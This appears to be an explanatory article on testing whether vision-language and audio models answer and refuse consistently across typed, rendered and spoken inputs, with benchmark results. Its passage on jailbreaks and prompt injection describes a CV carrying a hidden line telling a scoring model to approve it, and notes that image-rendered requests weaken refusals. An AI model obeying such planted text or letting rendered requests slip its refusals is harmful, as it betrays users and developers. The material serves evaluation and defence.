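# Cross-modal consistency checks for vision-language and audio models

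## How one model reads text, images and speech

In a cross-modal consistency check, a tester gives an AI model the same content as typed text, as a picture of that text and as recorded speech, then compares what the model does each time. Researchers call each form a modality. A vision-language model takes images as well as text, an audio language model takes sound directly, and some recent models take all three. Cross-modal consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answer, or behaves the same way, across modalities.

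A user can ask an assistant to cancel a three o'clock appointment by typing the request, photographing a sticky note that says it, or speaking. The words are the same, but developers' rules can treat them differently. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, instructions that a user types as ordinary unquoted text carry the user's authority. Images, quoted passages and tool outputs carry none by default, and the model should ignore instructions inside them unless someone with authority has told it otherwise. The model should therefore follow the typed request, but should follow the sticky note only if the user adds something like "do what this says". The *Model Spec* also lists audio with images as multimodal data. Read literally, that would leave spoken requests without authority too, which can hardly be what anyone wants from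 a voice assistant.

Other behaviour should be the same across text, images and speech. A model should give the same answer whether a sum is handwritten or typed, and it should refuse a request for help with building a weapon in any form.

### From words, pixels and sound to one sequence

A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. To convert typed text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and the model looks up the vector it learned for each token in training. The list has about 250,000 entries in Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, the model that Alibaba's Qwen Team describes in *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026). The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the sequence so far, picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, writes the probability of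 a whole text as the product of these next-token probabilities, p(t₁, …, tₙ) = ∏ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁). When there is a picture, each factor also depends on it.

Pixels can't be looked up in a list as text tokens can, so a separate neural network, the image encoder, cuts the picture into small squares called patches and turns each patch into a vector. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) gives the usual formula for the number of vectors: HW/(D²P²) for a tile of H by W pixels, where patches are P pixels wide and each D-by-D block of neighbours is merged into one. A 448-pixel square tile with 14-pixel patches and 2-by-2 merging therefore yields 256 vectors. A small connecting network, the projector, then converts these vectors to the length that the language model uses. In the typical design that *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes, the image vectors go before the text vectors,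 and the language model processes them all as one sequence.

Models process sound in a similar way. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash first turns a recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy each pitch band holds, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. Its audio encoder compresses every sixteen columns into one vector, so the language model receives 6.25 vectors a second, or about 62 for a ten-second request. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) instead feeds its language model two streams, one of continuous vectors and one of discrete audio tokens from a fixed codebook, each at 25 a second. In *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn that discrete tokens can lose acoustic cues that matter for safety, while continuous vectors keep more of the voice and give an attacker more to exploit.

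The same word is encoded differently in each modality, which matters for consistency. In a given sentence, the typed word "cancel" always becomes the same token or tokens. A photographed "cancel" is spread over patches whose vectors vary with the handwriting, the lighting and the surrounding objects, and the vectors for a spoken "cancel" vary with the speaker. The architecture doesn't force the model to respond to all of these in the same way, so the model has to learn this in training. Training can teach it to recognise the word well in every form but still leave it poor at acting on the word consistently.

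### Transcribing first, or listening directly

Many voice assistants avoid the problem by using speech recognition software to transcribe what the person said, then giving only the transcript to an ordinary text model. This arrangement, called a cascade, is older than direct audio input and often still better. *ChipChat* (2025) cites several studies in which cascades built from strong parts were more accurate than direct models at understanding speech and holding a dialogue. However, transcripts leave out information such as tone, emphasis and sarcasm.

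What a comparison of typed and spoken requests tests depends on whether the system transcribes speech first or takes sound directly. In a cascade, a perfect transcript gives the language model exactly the tokens it would have received from a keyboard, so its responses can differ only through randomness in word choice. The comparison therefore mostly tests the transcriber. In a model that takes sound directly, a difference could arise at any stage. The same distinction applies to images, because some systems extract the writing with text recognition software and pass on only that text.

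In practice, a model that takes audio directly can behave much like a cascade, which transcribes speech and passes the text to a language model. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) tested whether direct models process speech differently by comparing three of them with cascades built around the same underlying language model. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On sorting news stories by topic, the model Ultravox reached 0.93 with its matching cascade. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, and in 81% of those shared errors the transcript was correct, so mishearing was not the cause. Billa also found the words of the transcript emerging in Ultravox's intermediate layers. Qwen2-Audio, however, had a kappa of only 0.54 on judging whether a sentence was positive or negative.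 These models are fairly old, and the results may not apply to current ones. Still, a tester cannot infer how a model handles speech from the label "direct audio" and has to measure it.

### Training a model to follow instructions and to refuse

In pretraining, the long first phase of training, a model learns to predict text. This gives it no particular tendency to follow instructions, so it may continue a question with more questions. Developers then teach it to do what people ask through instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses. Refusal training is similar, but it rewards the model for declining harmful requests.

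Both have relied mostly on text. Written instructions are plentiful, and the images that developers add usually serve another purpose. A common recipe, which *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) follows, first trains only the projector on 558,000 image-text pairs, then trains the projector and the language model together on 665,000 examples of instructions about images. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) points out that in data of this kind, the image is something to describe or answer questions about, and speech is usually something to transcribe. The command itself comes as text. Some developers leave the other modality out of this stage altogether. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) tunes speech models for a task with text alone, then gives them speech, relying on the skill to transfer.

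Behaviour learned from text does not always carry over to other kinds of input. A model may recognise a request in a photograph but not obey or refuse it as it would if the request were typed. Zhang and colleagues attribute models' weaker tendency to follow instructions in images to text-centred tuning, and their fine-tuning experiments support this explanation.

This is not true of every model. In the main phase of Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash's pretraining, text made up less than half of the tokens, 1.1 trillion of roughly 2.5 trillion. Its later training covers text, vision and audio together, and part of the reward is for consistency between them. The Qwen Team had reason to add that reward, since audio requests were still harder for the model than the same requests in text. As more developers train this way, the gaps between modalities may shrink, at least for the behaviours they reward.

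Testing has also leaned towards text. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) provides 596 prompts for measuring how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, all for text-only conversations. OpenAI uses separate internal tests to measure behaviour with images.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Work on modalities often discusses jailbreaks and prompt injections, two kinds of attack that people often confuse. A jailbreak is an input a user gives a model to make it comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that someone plants in material the model is processing, such as a web page, to divert the model from its user's task. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications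 and an applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter has asked for nothing improper, and a model that refuses everything it was trained to refuse could still follow the hidden instruction, because approving a CV is harmless. David C explains that a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, and only ever predicts the next token.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology classified jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) called a misclassification. By his test, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted and untrusted text.

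Consistency checks need to distinguish jailbreaks from injections, because putting the text in an image can affect them in opposite ways. A jailbreak succeeds when the model fails to refuse a harmful request, and an injection succeeds when the model obeys a planted instruction it should have ignored. If text-centred training leaves the model less likely both to refuse and to obey when the text is in an image, then using an image should help jailbreaks and hinder injections. Zhang and colleagues use this explanation to reconcile earlier findings that models refuse less when the request is in an image with their own finding that planted instructions are more effective as text. A single consistency score would combine a dangerous difference with a protective one, so a useful check has to record which modality produced which behaviour.

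### Auditing a model and flagging an input

The same comparison can serve two purposes, one of which is an audit before release. The auditor prepares hundreds or thousands of matched inputs, which are versions of one item in different modalities that carry the same information for the task. The auditor then looks for patterns across all of them, so the findings don't depend on any single item. The auditor usually knows the right answer, can repeat a trial to rule out chance, and can spend a week on the audit.

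The other purpose is to flag suspicious inputs while the model is in use. An image or recording arrives from a stranger with no matched version, so the system has to make one, for instance by transcribing the recording. It then runs the model again and immediately decides whether any difference between the results is suspicious. Any mistake in the conversion also shows up as a difference. Attacks are usually rare, too. If one input in a thousand is an attack and the detector flags 5% of the harmless ones, reviewers will see about fifty false alarms for every attack.

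In *Lost in Translation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available vision-language model, the same problems as text and as images in separate sessions. On school-level maths word problems, the model got 96% right as text and 54% as images, and in 42% of the pairs it got only one version right. That is a useful audit finding, but a runtime alarm based on the same check would have gone off on at least two in five harmless questions. Newer models read images far better, but a runtime alarm is still only useful if harmless disagreement is rare, whereas an audit can measure how common it is.

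### What a disagreement can mean

When a model handles typed content differently from the same content spoken or photographed, there are three broad explanations, and they call for different responses.

A model can answer inconsistently across modalities simply because it misperceived the input. In one of Billa's test questions, the speech recognition transcribed "mountie" as "Amante", which removed the clue pointing to Canada, and the answer came out as New York City instead of Toronto. Noise makes such errors more common. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 2 points ahead of a cascade to 5.6 points behind on judging sentiment. An auditor can partly control for these errors by asking the model to write out what it saw or heard.

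Another possibility is that someone has manipulated the input by adding something to the image or audio that misleads the model and that a plain text version would lack. The idea goes back at least to 2021, when researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten label on an apple. Their image classifier CLIP read the label correctly but identified the apple as the product named on it. A text description of the fruit alone would have produced a different answer, and detectors look for that kind of mismatch.

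The remaining explanation is that the model is misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers did not intend. In the mild form, nobody tampered with anything and the model recognised every word, but its refusals do not extend to photographs. In the more worrying form, the model has an unwanted aim or a hidden trigger that shows in one modality but not in another. A disagreement over one input cannot establish the more worrying form. The tester needs a pattern across many inputs, after ruling out misreading and tampering. Even then, the mild form is usually more likely, because ordinary text-centred training can produce it.

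## Preparing the same content as text, image and speech

If a model answers a typed question and a photo of the same question differently, the difference is evidence about the model only if both versions contain the same information and the model can read both. Testers therefore first choose items that keep the same information in every modality tested. They then convert the items, confirm that the model can read or hear the results, keep the surrounding prompt the same, and run each version several times to see how much the answers vary by chance.

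### Choosing items that survive conversion

In *Cross-Modal Consistency in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) formally defined a good conversion. They split a task into data d, such as an equation, and a query q, such as "solve for x". A converter K turns the data from one modality into another, and it is information-preserving for q if the converted data keeps everything needed to answer q. Both versions then have the same right answer, and a model M is consistent if M(d, q) = M(K(d), q) for every item.

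Whether a converter preserves enough information depends on the query. A transcript of a phone call is enough to answer "what time is the appointment?" but not "did the caller sound upset?" Zhang and colleagues mention that a suitable converter may be hard to find for emotion in speech. They used screenshot software to convert text to images and text recognition software to convert images to text, and they checked every item by hand.

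This works well for ordinary prose. They also treated diagrams and equations as convertible, which is more doubtful. One of their tasks shows coloured circles joined by arrows and asks which colour a path reaches after a given number of steps. The text version lists the arrows as rules in shuffled order. Both versions have the same right answer, so the pair meets the formal condition, but the model traces a path in the picture and looks up rules in the text. A difference in accuracy could come from these different ways of solving the task.

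Formulas pose another problem because the typed version is usually LaTeX, a typesetting code, while the image shows the finished formula. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4V to copy out the images, it reproduced 98% of the prose items but only 68% of the easier equations and 76% of the harder ones. Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (*Same Content, Different Answers*, 2025) excluded LaTeX because different code can produce the same formula, which makes the correct transcription ambiguous. They also dropped questions longer than 800 characters.

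Code and page layout are difficult to convert because spacing can be part of the meaning. In some programming languages, indentation determines which commands belong together. An image shows indentation only as a gap whose size the model has to estimate, and speech loses it. In *VISTA-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) rendered code and formulas as images, but they needed a special process for each. A second model then compared every image with its source, and people reviewed the doubtful ones. This produced 1,500 matched items.

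### Checking that the model can read the text

To check that the images are legible, the tester next asks the model to transcribe each one, compares the transcription with the original text, and keeps only the items that the model read correctly. The usual measure of transcription error is the character error rate, (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I are the numbers of characters that the model substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of characters in the original.

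Suppose an image contains the text "Cancel my 3 pm call" and the model writes "Cancel my 8 pm calls". Ignoring spaces, the original has 15 characters. The model changed one character and added another, so the character error rate is 2/15, or about 0.13. The word error rate, calculated the same way with whole words, is 2/5, or 0.4. Both rates can exceed 1 when a model adds a lot of text, as *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities* (2025) points out. Trivial differences can also inflate them, so *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR* (2026), which tests text recognition on Lakota documents, standardises spaces and the encoding of accented letters before counting.

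In the example, the rate counts the harmless extra "s" the same as the wrong hour, which does matter. Keeping only perfectly read items avoids having to decide which errors matter. Van Sprang and colleagues did this, but they compared only letters and digits, so "3.5" and "35" would have looked the same. Including mathematical symbols in the comparison made almost no difference to their results. GPT-5-mini read 99.0% of their questions perfectly, and the weakest of the 15 models read 70.3%. Removing the misread questions barely changed how consistent the models were, so misreading was not the main cause of disagreement on those clean images.

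A perfect transcription doesn't prove that a model read every word, because models sometimes write the text that seems likely instead of the text on the page. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters on 1,455 pages of English, Chinese and Korean text and asked 15 systems to transcribe them. When the letters inside English words were out of order, Qwen3.5-4B restored the correct spelling in 27% of cases and olmOCR-2-7B in 59%. Gemini 3 Flash and traditional text recognition software never did. A model that does this could pass the gate by guessing a word it couldn't make out. Including names and numbers that can't be inferred from context makes guessing harder.

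### Lettering and colour can change the answer

The appearance of words in an image can affect a model's response even when the model reads them correctly. In *Revealing the Impact of Visual Text Style on Attribute-based Descriptions*, Wang, Larson and Zhao (2026) wrote the names of 32 cat and dog breeds on blank images. They used eight plain fonts in black and eight script fonts in assorted colours, and removed images that either of their two models misread. They then asked each model for adjectives describing the breed. Using 36 images, five wordings of the question and five repeats, they collected 900 lists per breed, style and model.

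They compared the lists using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of word frequencies. It is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the lists share no words. For both Qwen2.5-VL-3B and GPT-4o-mini, the lists for fonts of different styles were further apart on average than the lists for fonts of the same style. Qwen's three most common adjectives changed with the style for 13 of the 32 breeds. For the Maine Coon, "gentle" replaced "strong" in the top three when the lettering was decorative instead of plain.

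Wang and colleagues also report a statistically significant difference for every breed, but this is less persuasive. They ran the models at temperature 0, which makes a model pick its most probable next token, so the repeats were probably near-copies rather than independent evidence. Their decorative style also changed font and colour together.

In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested colour separately by rendering 100 short sentences that mixed praise and criticism in 37 versions each. One version was all black, and the other 36 had either the positive or the negative words in one of six colours at one of three strengths. Four models labelled each version positive, neutral or negative, which the researchers scored as +1, 0 and −1. Compared with black text, Qwen2-VL-7B's average score rose by as much as 0.42 when the positive words were green or blue, and fell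 by as much as 0.48 when the negative words were red. IDEFICS2-8B's shifts ranged from +0.16 to −0.36.

Colour never shifted the results of the two LLaVA models by more than 0.06, but that may partly be because they read rendered text poorly. On a separate test of questions about rendered passages, they scored about 0.05 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for Qwen2-VL. The colour effect also depended on the sentence. When Ide and colleagues put all the praise in one half of a longer text and all the criticism in the other, Qwen2-VL's output always matched the second half, whatever the colours. All four models date from 2024, so the effects may differ in size for current models.

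Findings on fonts are mixed. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B answered 76.0% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, when they were given as text, 68.5% when they were shown as images in Arial and 64.5% in a handwriting font. Larger type improved accuracy up to a point. However, these scores include any questions that the model misread. Van Sprang and colleagues, who removed misread questions, found that colour and resolution affected accuracy but font did not.

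A tester who uses only one style cannot separate the effect of images in general from the effect of that style. It is better to render each item in several ordinary styles and report how much the answers vary between them. Each style needs its own legibility check, because Ide and colleagues found that models go from misreading text to reading it correctly over a narrow range of contrast, and that this range depends on the model and the type size.

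### Turning text into speech

Recording people reading thousands of prompts is expensive, so testers mostly use synthetic voices. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an early example. The company used its speech generator, Voice Engine, to convert its existing text tests to audio, then gave the audio to GPT-4o and scored the words of the replies.

OpenAI listed several limits of using synthetic speech. Equations and code are awkward to read aloud, and speech loses the spaces and symbols used for layout, so the company avoided such items or rewrote them first. A wrong answer could be caused by the synthetic voice instead of the model. Synthetic prompts may also differ from real ones, which have varied intonation, background noise and other people talking.

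Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, describe errors that occur when a speech generator reads exam questions directly. The Roman numerals in a list became "one" and "two" and ran into the abbreviations after them, and the blank at the end of a fill-in question disappeared. They had a language model rewrite each question in speakable words, so that the blank became the word "blank". But rewriting can add information. The formula H₂PO₄⁻ became "dihydrogen phosphate", which would give away the answer to a question about the compound's name. The typed version of a matched pair should therefore use the rewritten words too.

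Some questions are not worth converting. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) dropped those that needed a diagram or asked a listener to keep track of too many things, then used a model to check that the rewritten versions still required the same reasoning. This reduced about 22,000 questions to 2,931. Results from such a set apply to questions that someone could plausibly ask aloud, which may be a small part of the original test.

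Test designers also have to decide how to handle punctuation. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) tests whether models can tell a spoken question from a statement by its intonation, and it omits the question mark from the typed version because the mark would give the answer away. Synthetic voices may also express punctuation unreliably. *SwanVoice* (2026) reports that punctuation in transcripts of conversation often doesn't match the speakers' pauses, and that a speech generator trained on these transcripts may learn to ignore it. Losing quotation marks is a particular problem for tests of obedience, because the marks can separate what a user is asking for from what the user is only quoting.

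In a legibility gate for speech, the tester first checks the recording. Wei and colleagues transcribed each clip with two speech recognisers and used the lower error rate, so that one recogniser's mistake would not count against a good clip. Even so, when people listened to 98 of the English clips with a nonzero error rate, they judged only 6 to be wrong. The tester then asks the model being tested to transcribe the clip, as with images.

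How well synthetic speech substitutes for real speech depends on what the tester measures, but it can work well for averages. In *Hearing is Believing?*, Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026) studied whether audio language models abandon correct answers when a user objects. As a check, they had three people record 100 maths problems that a synthetic voice had also read. Qwen2-Audio solved 47% with the synthetic voice and 49% on average with the human voices, and it abandoned about 70% of its correct answers in both cases.

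For individual items, synthetic speech looks less reliable. In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) made synthetic copies of 507 Turkish recordings and ran both sets through six speech recognisers. With one generator's stock voices, the whole synthetic set was about as useful for estimating the real error rate as nine randomly chosen real recordings. In 24% of cases, a recogniser made a mistake on the synthetic copy but not on the original. Cloning each speaker's voice and adding the acoustics of the original recording made the best set as useful as 122 real recordings, with a wide uncertainty range of 49 to 239. The study tested speech recognisers, not audio language models, but a consistency check compares items one by one, so errors caused only by a synthetic voice would look like effects of modality.

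Accent and noise add more variation. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested speech recognition on British accents and found that the average word error rate rose from 6.0% for clean recordings to 11.8% with noise and 28.6% with several problems combined. The effect on a model's answers depends on how the system handles speech. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), accented speech lowered cascades' task completion rate by 10 percentage points on average, but no direct speech model lost a significant amount of accuracy. With noise, cascades lost 10 points and direct models lost 4. A tester can use clean speech for the main comparison and test accents and noise separately, so that their effects don't get mixed up with the effect of speech itself.

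### Fixing the prompt and repeating each version

Only the modality of the content should change between versions. Zhang and colleagues put the query inside the image with the data because they wanted no typed text in the image condition. This changed the modality of the instruction too, so a lower score could mean that the model was worse at following the instruction rather than at solving the problem. Typing the same instruction in every version avoids this ambiguity.

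When the content is itself a request, the image version may include a typed instruction such as "do what this says" to give the words in the image the user's authority. The typed and spoken versions then need an equivalent instruction.

The rules for answering should also stay the same across modalities, including whether the model may reason step by step. Liu and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning hardly affected Qwen3-VL-8B but substantially improved InternVL3.5-8B on two of four tests. The model has to stay the same too. Lin and colleagues compared GPT-5, which solved 74.8% of competition maths problems as text, with GPT-realtime, which solved 6.1% as speech, but they acknowledge that comparing different systems cannot isolate the effect of modality.

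The tester also has to measure how often the model's answer changes when the same input is repeated. Suppose a model chooses between two options and picks the right one 80% of the time, whether the question is typed or in an image. A single typed run and a single image run will then disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, as often as two typed runs would, although modality has no effect. The tester therefore runs each version several times and checks whether answers disagree more between modalities than within each one.

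Many testers set the temperature to 0 instead, as van Sprang et al. and Wei et al. did. This removes most of the randomness, but a single answer then doesn't show whether the model gave it a much higher probability than the alternatives or only a slightly higher one. If the probabilities were close, something as small as a different font could change the answer.

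## Scoring agreement, and how often models disagree on harmless questions

After collecting a model's answers to matched inputs, a tester has to score how well the answers agree. Comparing accuracy on text with accuracy on images is not enough, because a model can get half the questions right in each form without getting the same half right. The tester also needs to know how often a model's answers to matched inputs differ on ordinary questions.

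### Three scores for answers

For questions with a known right answer, van Sprang and colleagues define three scores. The Render-Equivalence Rate (RER) is the share of all questions to which the model gives the same answer in every form, right or wrong. The Cross-Modality Failure Rate (CFR) is the share of questions that the model gets wrong in at least one form, counting only questions it gets right in at least one other form. Max Modal Coverage (MMC) is the share of all questions that the model gets right in at least one form, which is the accuracy it would reach if someone picked the best form for each question.

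Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each in three forms. It gets 72 right in every form and gives the same wrong answer in every form to 8. It gets 18 right in some forms only, and gives differing wrong answers to the last 2. Then:

RER = (72 + 8) / 100 = 0.80

CFR = 18 / (72 + 18) = 0.20

MMC = (72 + 18) / 100 = 0.90

The RER counts the 8 identical errors as agreement, so a model that answered "B" to everything would score a perfect 1. On a set of maths word problems, the small model DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny had an RER of 20.3%, an MMC of 16.0% and a CFR of 98.7%. It therefore got about 0.2% of the problems right in every form, and nearly all of its agreement was on responses that counted as wrong.

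RERs are also hard to compare between tests because adding more forms lowers the score even if the model hasn't changed. For example, two random guesses at a four-option question agree 25% of the time, but three all agree only about 6% of the time.

### A paired test for refusals

With harmful requests, the tester usually wants to know whether the model refused, so each response is scored as either a refusal or not. Suppose a tester gives a model 200 harmful requests, each as typed text and as an image. The model refuses 180 in both forms, 14 only as text, 4 only as images and 2 in neither. It refused 194 of the typed requests (97%) and 184 of the images (92%), a net gap of 5 points. But it treated the two forms differently for 18 requests, or 9%. The net gap is smaller because the 4 requests refused only as images cancel out 4 of the 14 refused only as text.

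McNemar's test checks whether a gap like this could be due to chance, using only the pairs that flipped. If modality made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of 18 tosses splitting 14 to 4 or more unevenly is 2 × (1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060) / 2¹⁸, or about 0.03. Chance alone would rarely produce this result, but the evidence isn't overwhelming.

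The net gap and the flip rate measure different things, so a tester should report both. If the model had refused 50 requests only as text and 40 only as images, the net gap would still be 5 points, but 45% of the pairs would have flipped and p would be about 0.34. A tester who looked only at the gap would miss how inconsistent the model was.

Raw agreement can also be misleading. In the original example, the model behaves the same way on 91% of pairs. But a model that refused 97% of typed requests and 92% of images, with no connection between the two, would behave the same way on 89% of pairs by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.14 in the original example.

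McNemar's test assumes that each form has one outcome and that the pairs are independent, so ten rewordings of one request can't be counted as ten pairs. If the tester runs each version several times, a paired permutation test is more suitable. It swaps the text and image results within randomly chosen pairs, recalculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times to see how often the shuffled gap is as large as the real one.

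### Fifteen models on typed and rendered questions

Van Sprang and colleagues applied their three scores in a benchmark called REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests). They gave 15 models the same questions as text, as an image, and as a mix of the two. The questions came from MMLU, the school science test ARC, the maths word problems of GSM-Symbolic, and a new set of algebra puzzles. The main scores cover only questions the model transcribed perfectly.

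All the models date from 2024 or 2025. The prompts asked them to think step by step, but van Sprang and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning modes of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and set GPT-5-mini's to minimal. The table gives REST results averaged over the four sets of questions, and results for REST+, a harder version that uses only MMLU.

| Model | REST RER (%) | REST CFR (%) | REST+ RER (%) | REST+ CFR (%) |
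|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7 | 8.7 | 67.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3 | 8.9 | 65.7 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7 | 13.6 | 69.4 | 30.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4 | 19.6 | 72.1 | 27.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.8 | 21.3 | 53.2 | 46.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 73.6 | 23.9 | 61.6 | 38.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 | 26.0 | 61.2 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.6 | 31.7 | 53.9 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3 | 40.3 | 63.8 | 32.4 |
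| Gemma 3 4B | 53.9 | 42.3 | 36.8 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 35.9 | 60.9 | 24.5 | 76.9 |
| InternVL3-2B | 32.9 | 63.7 | 31.8 | 69.9 |
| Phi-3.5 | 19.4 | 79.3 | 14.1 | 91.7 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 82.3 | 11.3 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6 | 98.0 | 5.8 | 96.2 |

Consistency on REST ranged from 6.6% to 90.7%, so even the best model changed its answer on almost one question in ten. More capable models were generally more consistent, but size alone didn't help much. InternVL3 improved only from 78.4% at 14 billion parameters to 80.8% at 78 billion, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 83.7%, slightly below the 32-billion version.

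Consistency can differ greatly between tasks, so a model's average is a poor guide to any one use. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave the same answer in all three forms for 87.6% of the science questions but only 13.3% of the algebra puzzles. GPT-5-mini varied less, from 85.8% on MMLU to 93.3% on the science questions.

Most models were more accurate when questions were given as text than as images. GPT-4o-mini, for example, got 84.4% of the MMLU questions right as text and 77.0% as images. This may be because the models had already seen these public test questions as text in training. Van Sprang and colleagues made the algebra puzzles, called SOEBench, to test this. They generated 150 new systems of equations with three to five unknowns, using only digits, simple operators and the letters A to E. The models could not have memorised the answers, and almost all of them read the puzzles perfectly.

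Inconsistency persisted on the new puzzles, so memorised test questions can't explain it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 48.0% as text and 48.7% as images, so the problem would not have shown up in a comparison of accuracies. But the model solved 71.3% in at least one form and only 24.7% in all three.

Van Sprang and colleagues also conclude from SOEBench that models are inherently better with text, but their results support this less well. Nine of the 15 models did better with text and six with images, and many of the differences were only one or two puzzles. Gemma 3 4B scored much higher with text (75.2% against 57.4%), while InternVL3-2B scored much higher with images (33.3% against 14.0%). Whether text has an advantage seems to depend on the model and the task.

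Telling a model to transcribe the question in an image before solving it had mixed results. GPT-5-mini gained about one point on every set of questions, and Phi-4 gained 9.0 points on the science questions. DeepSeek-VL2-Small lost about 13 points on both MMLU and the science questions. Qwen2.5-VL-32B lost 3.5 points on MMLU but gained 10.1 on the algebra puzzles. A detector that uses the model's own transcription as the text version of a question could therefore introduce new disagreements, even when the transcription is perfect.

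The differences were larger when the image was a photograph instead of printed words. In a smaller test, van Sprang and colleagues asked six models yes-or-no questions about chess positions, which they showed as a photograph, a diagram or a written list of pieces. GPT-5-mini was right 96.4% of the time with the list, 94.0% with the diagram and 61.5% with the photograph. Its RER was 77.5%, the highest of the six models.

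### Ten images of every question

REST+ measures the effect of an image's appearance. For each of 1,085 MMLU questions, van Sprang and colleagues compared the typed version with ten images of it. Nine combined three fonts with three resolutions (50, 100 and 200 dots per inch), and the tenth was in colour. InternVL3-14B had the highest RER, at 72.1%, and GPT-5-mini scored 67.6%.

Comparing more versions gives more chances for one to differ, so these lower scores don't mean that any single image was much more likely to change the answer. If each of ten images independently had a 3% chance of changing the answer, all ten would match the typed version only 74% of the time. A detector that makes many variants of an input and raises an alarm if any disagrees would have the same problem.

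Resolution affected some models even when they read the words correctly. GPT-5-mini's consistency rose from 75.1% at the lowest resolution to 84.0% at the highest. Claude Haiku 4.5's hardly changed, going from 78.5% to 76.8%, but only because misread questions were excluded. With them included, its consistency was 53.6% at the lowest resolution, where it transcribed only 57.4% of the images perfectly. Misread questions aren't filtered out when a detector is in use, so the unfiltered figures are the relevant ones for setting an alarm threshold.

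Every model was more accurate with at least one of the six colours than with black, but this may be due to chance. Each question had only one coloured image, so each colour covered about 181 questions, while black covered all 1,085. A score of 85% on 181 questions has a standard error of nearly 3 points, and the best of six such scores will often beat the black score by luck. The questions in blue may also have been harder, since most of the stronger models scored lower on them than on black text. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), which tests models on conflicting evidence, found that changing the appearance of a whole passage had little effect, but highlighting only the part that contained the answer had a much larger effect.

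### Newer models handle printed words better

The models in REST are now at least a year old. Later results suggest that stronger models have much less trouble with printed words but still have trouble with pictures. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words in 1,516 MMLU questions with pictures of the things they named, so a question about cards and aces had small images within its sentences. Across 42 models, accuracy fell by an average of 19.6 points, with average drops of 10.1 points for models trained for reasoning and 25.5 for the others.

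As a control on nine of the models, Hua and colleagues replaced the same words with images of the written words. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 97.6%, Claude Opus 4.6's from 98.4% to 97.6%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 92.5% to 91.7%. These three models lost between 4 and 8 points when pictures of the things replaced the words. The older LLaVA-OneVision-7B dropped from 71.0% to 31.5% with images of the written words.

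This test is easier on the models than REST in some ways, because most of each question stays as ordinary text and Hua and colleagues kept only questions that an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, could answer. But pictures can be ambiguous, which makes the test harder. Two people who matched a sample of the pictures to words, choosing from four options, were right 92% and 89% of the time, so some of the loss with pictures probably comes from imperfect matches between pictures and words.

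Hua and colleagues report accuracies but not how often the answers differed. The accuracies do limit the possible disagreement rate. If a question has one right answer, two answers can differ only when at least one is wrong, so the disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. It also can't be smaller than the difference between them. GPT-5.1 got 2.0% of the typed questions wrong and 2.4% of those with written words as images, so its two answers differed on between 0.4% and 4.4% of questions. The range is 0.8% to 4.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.8% to 15.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

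### The same thing as a word, a picture and a sound

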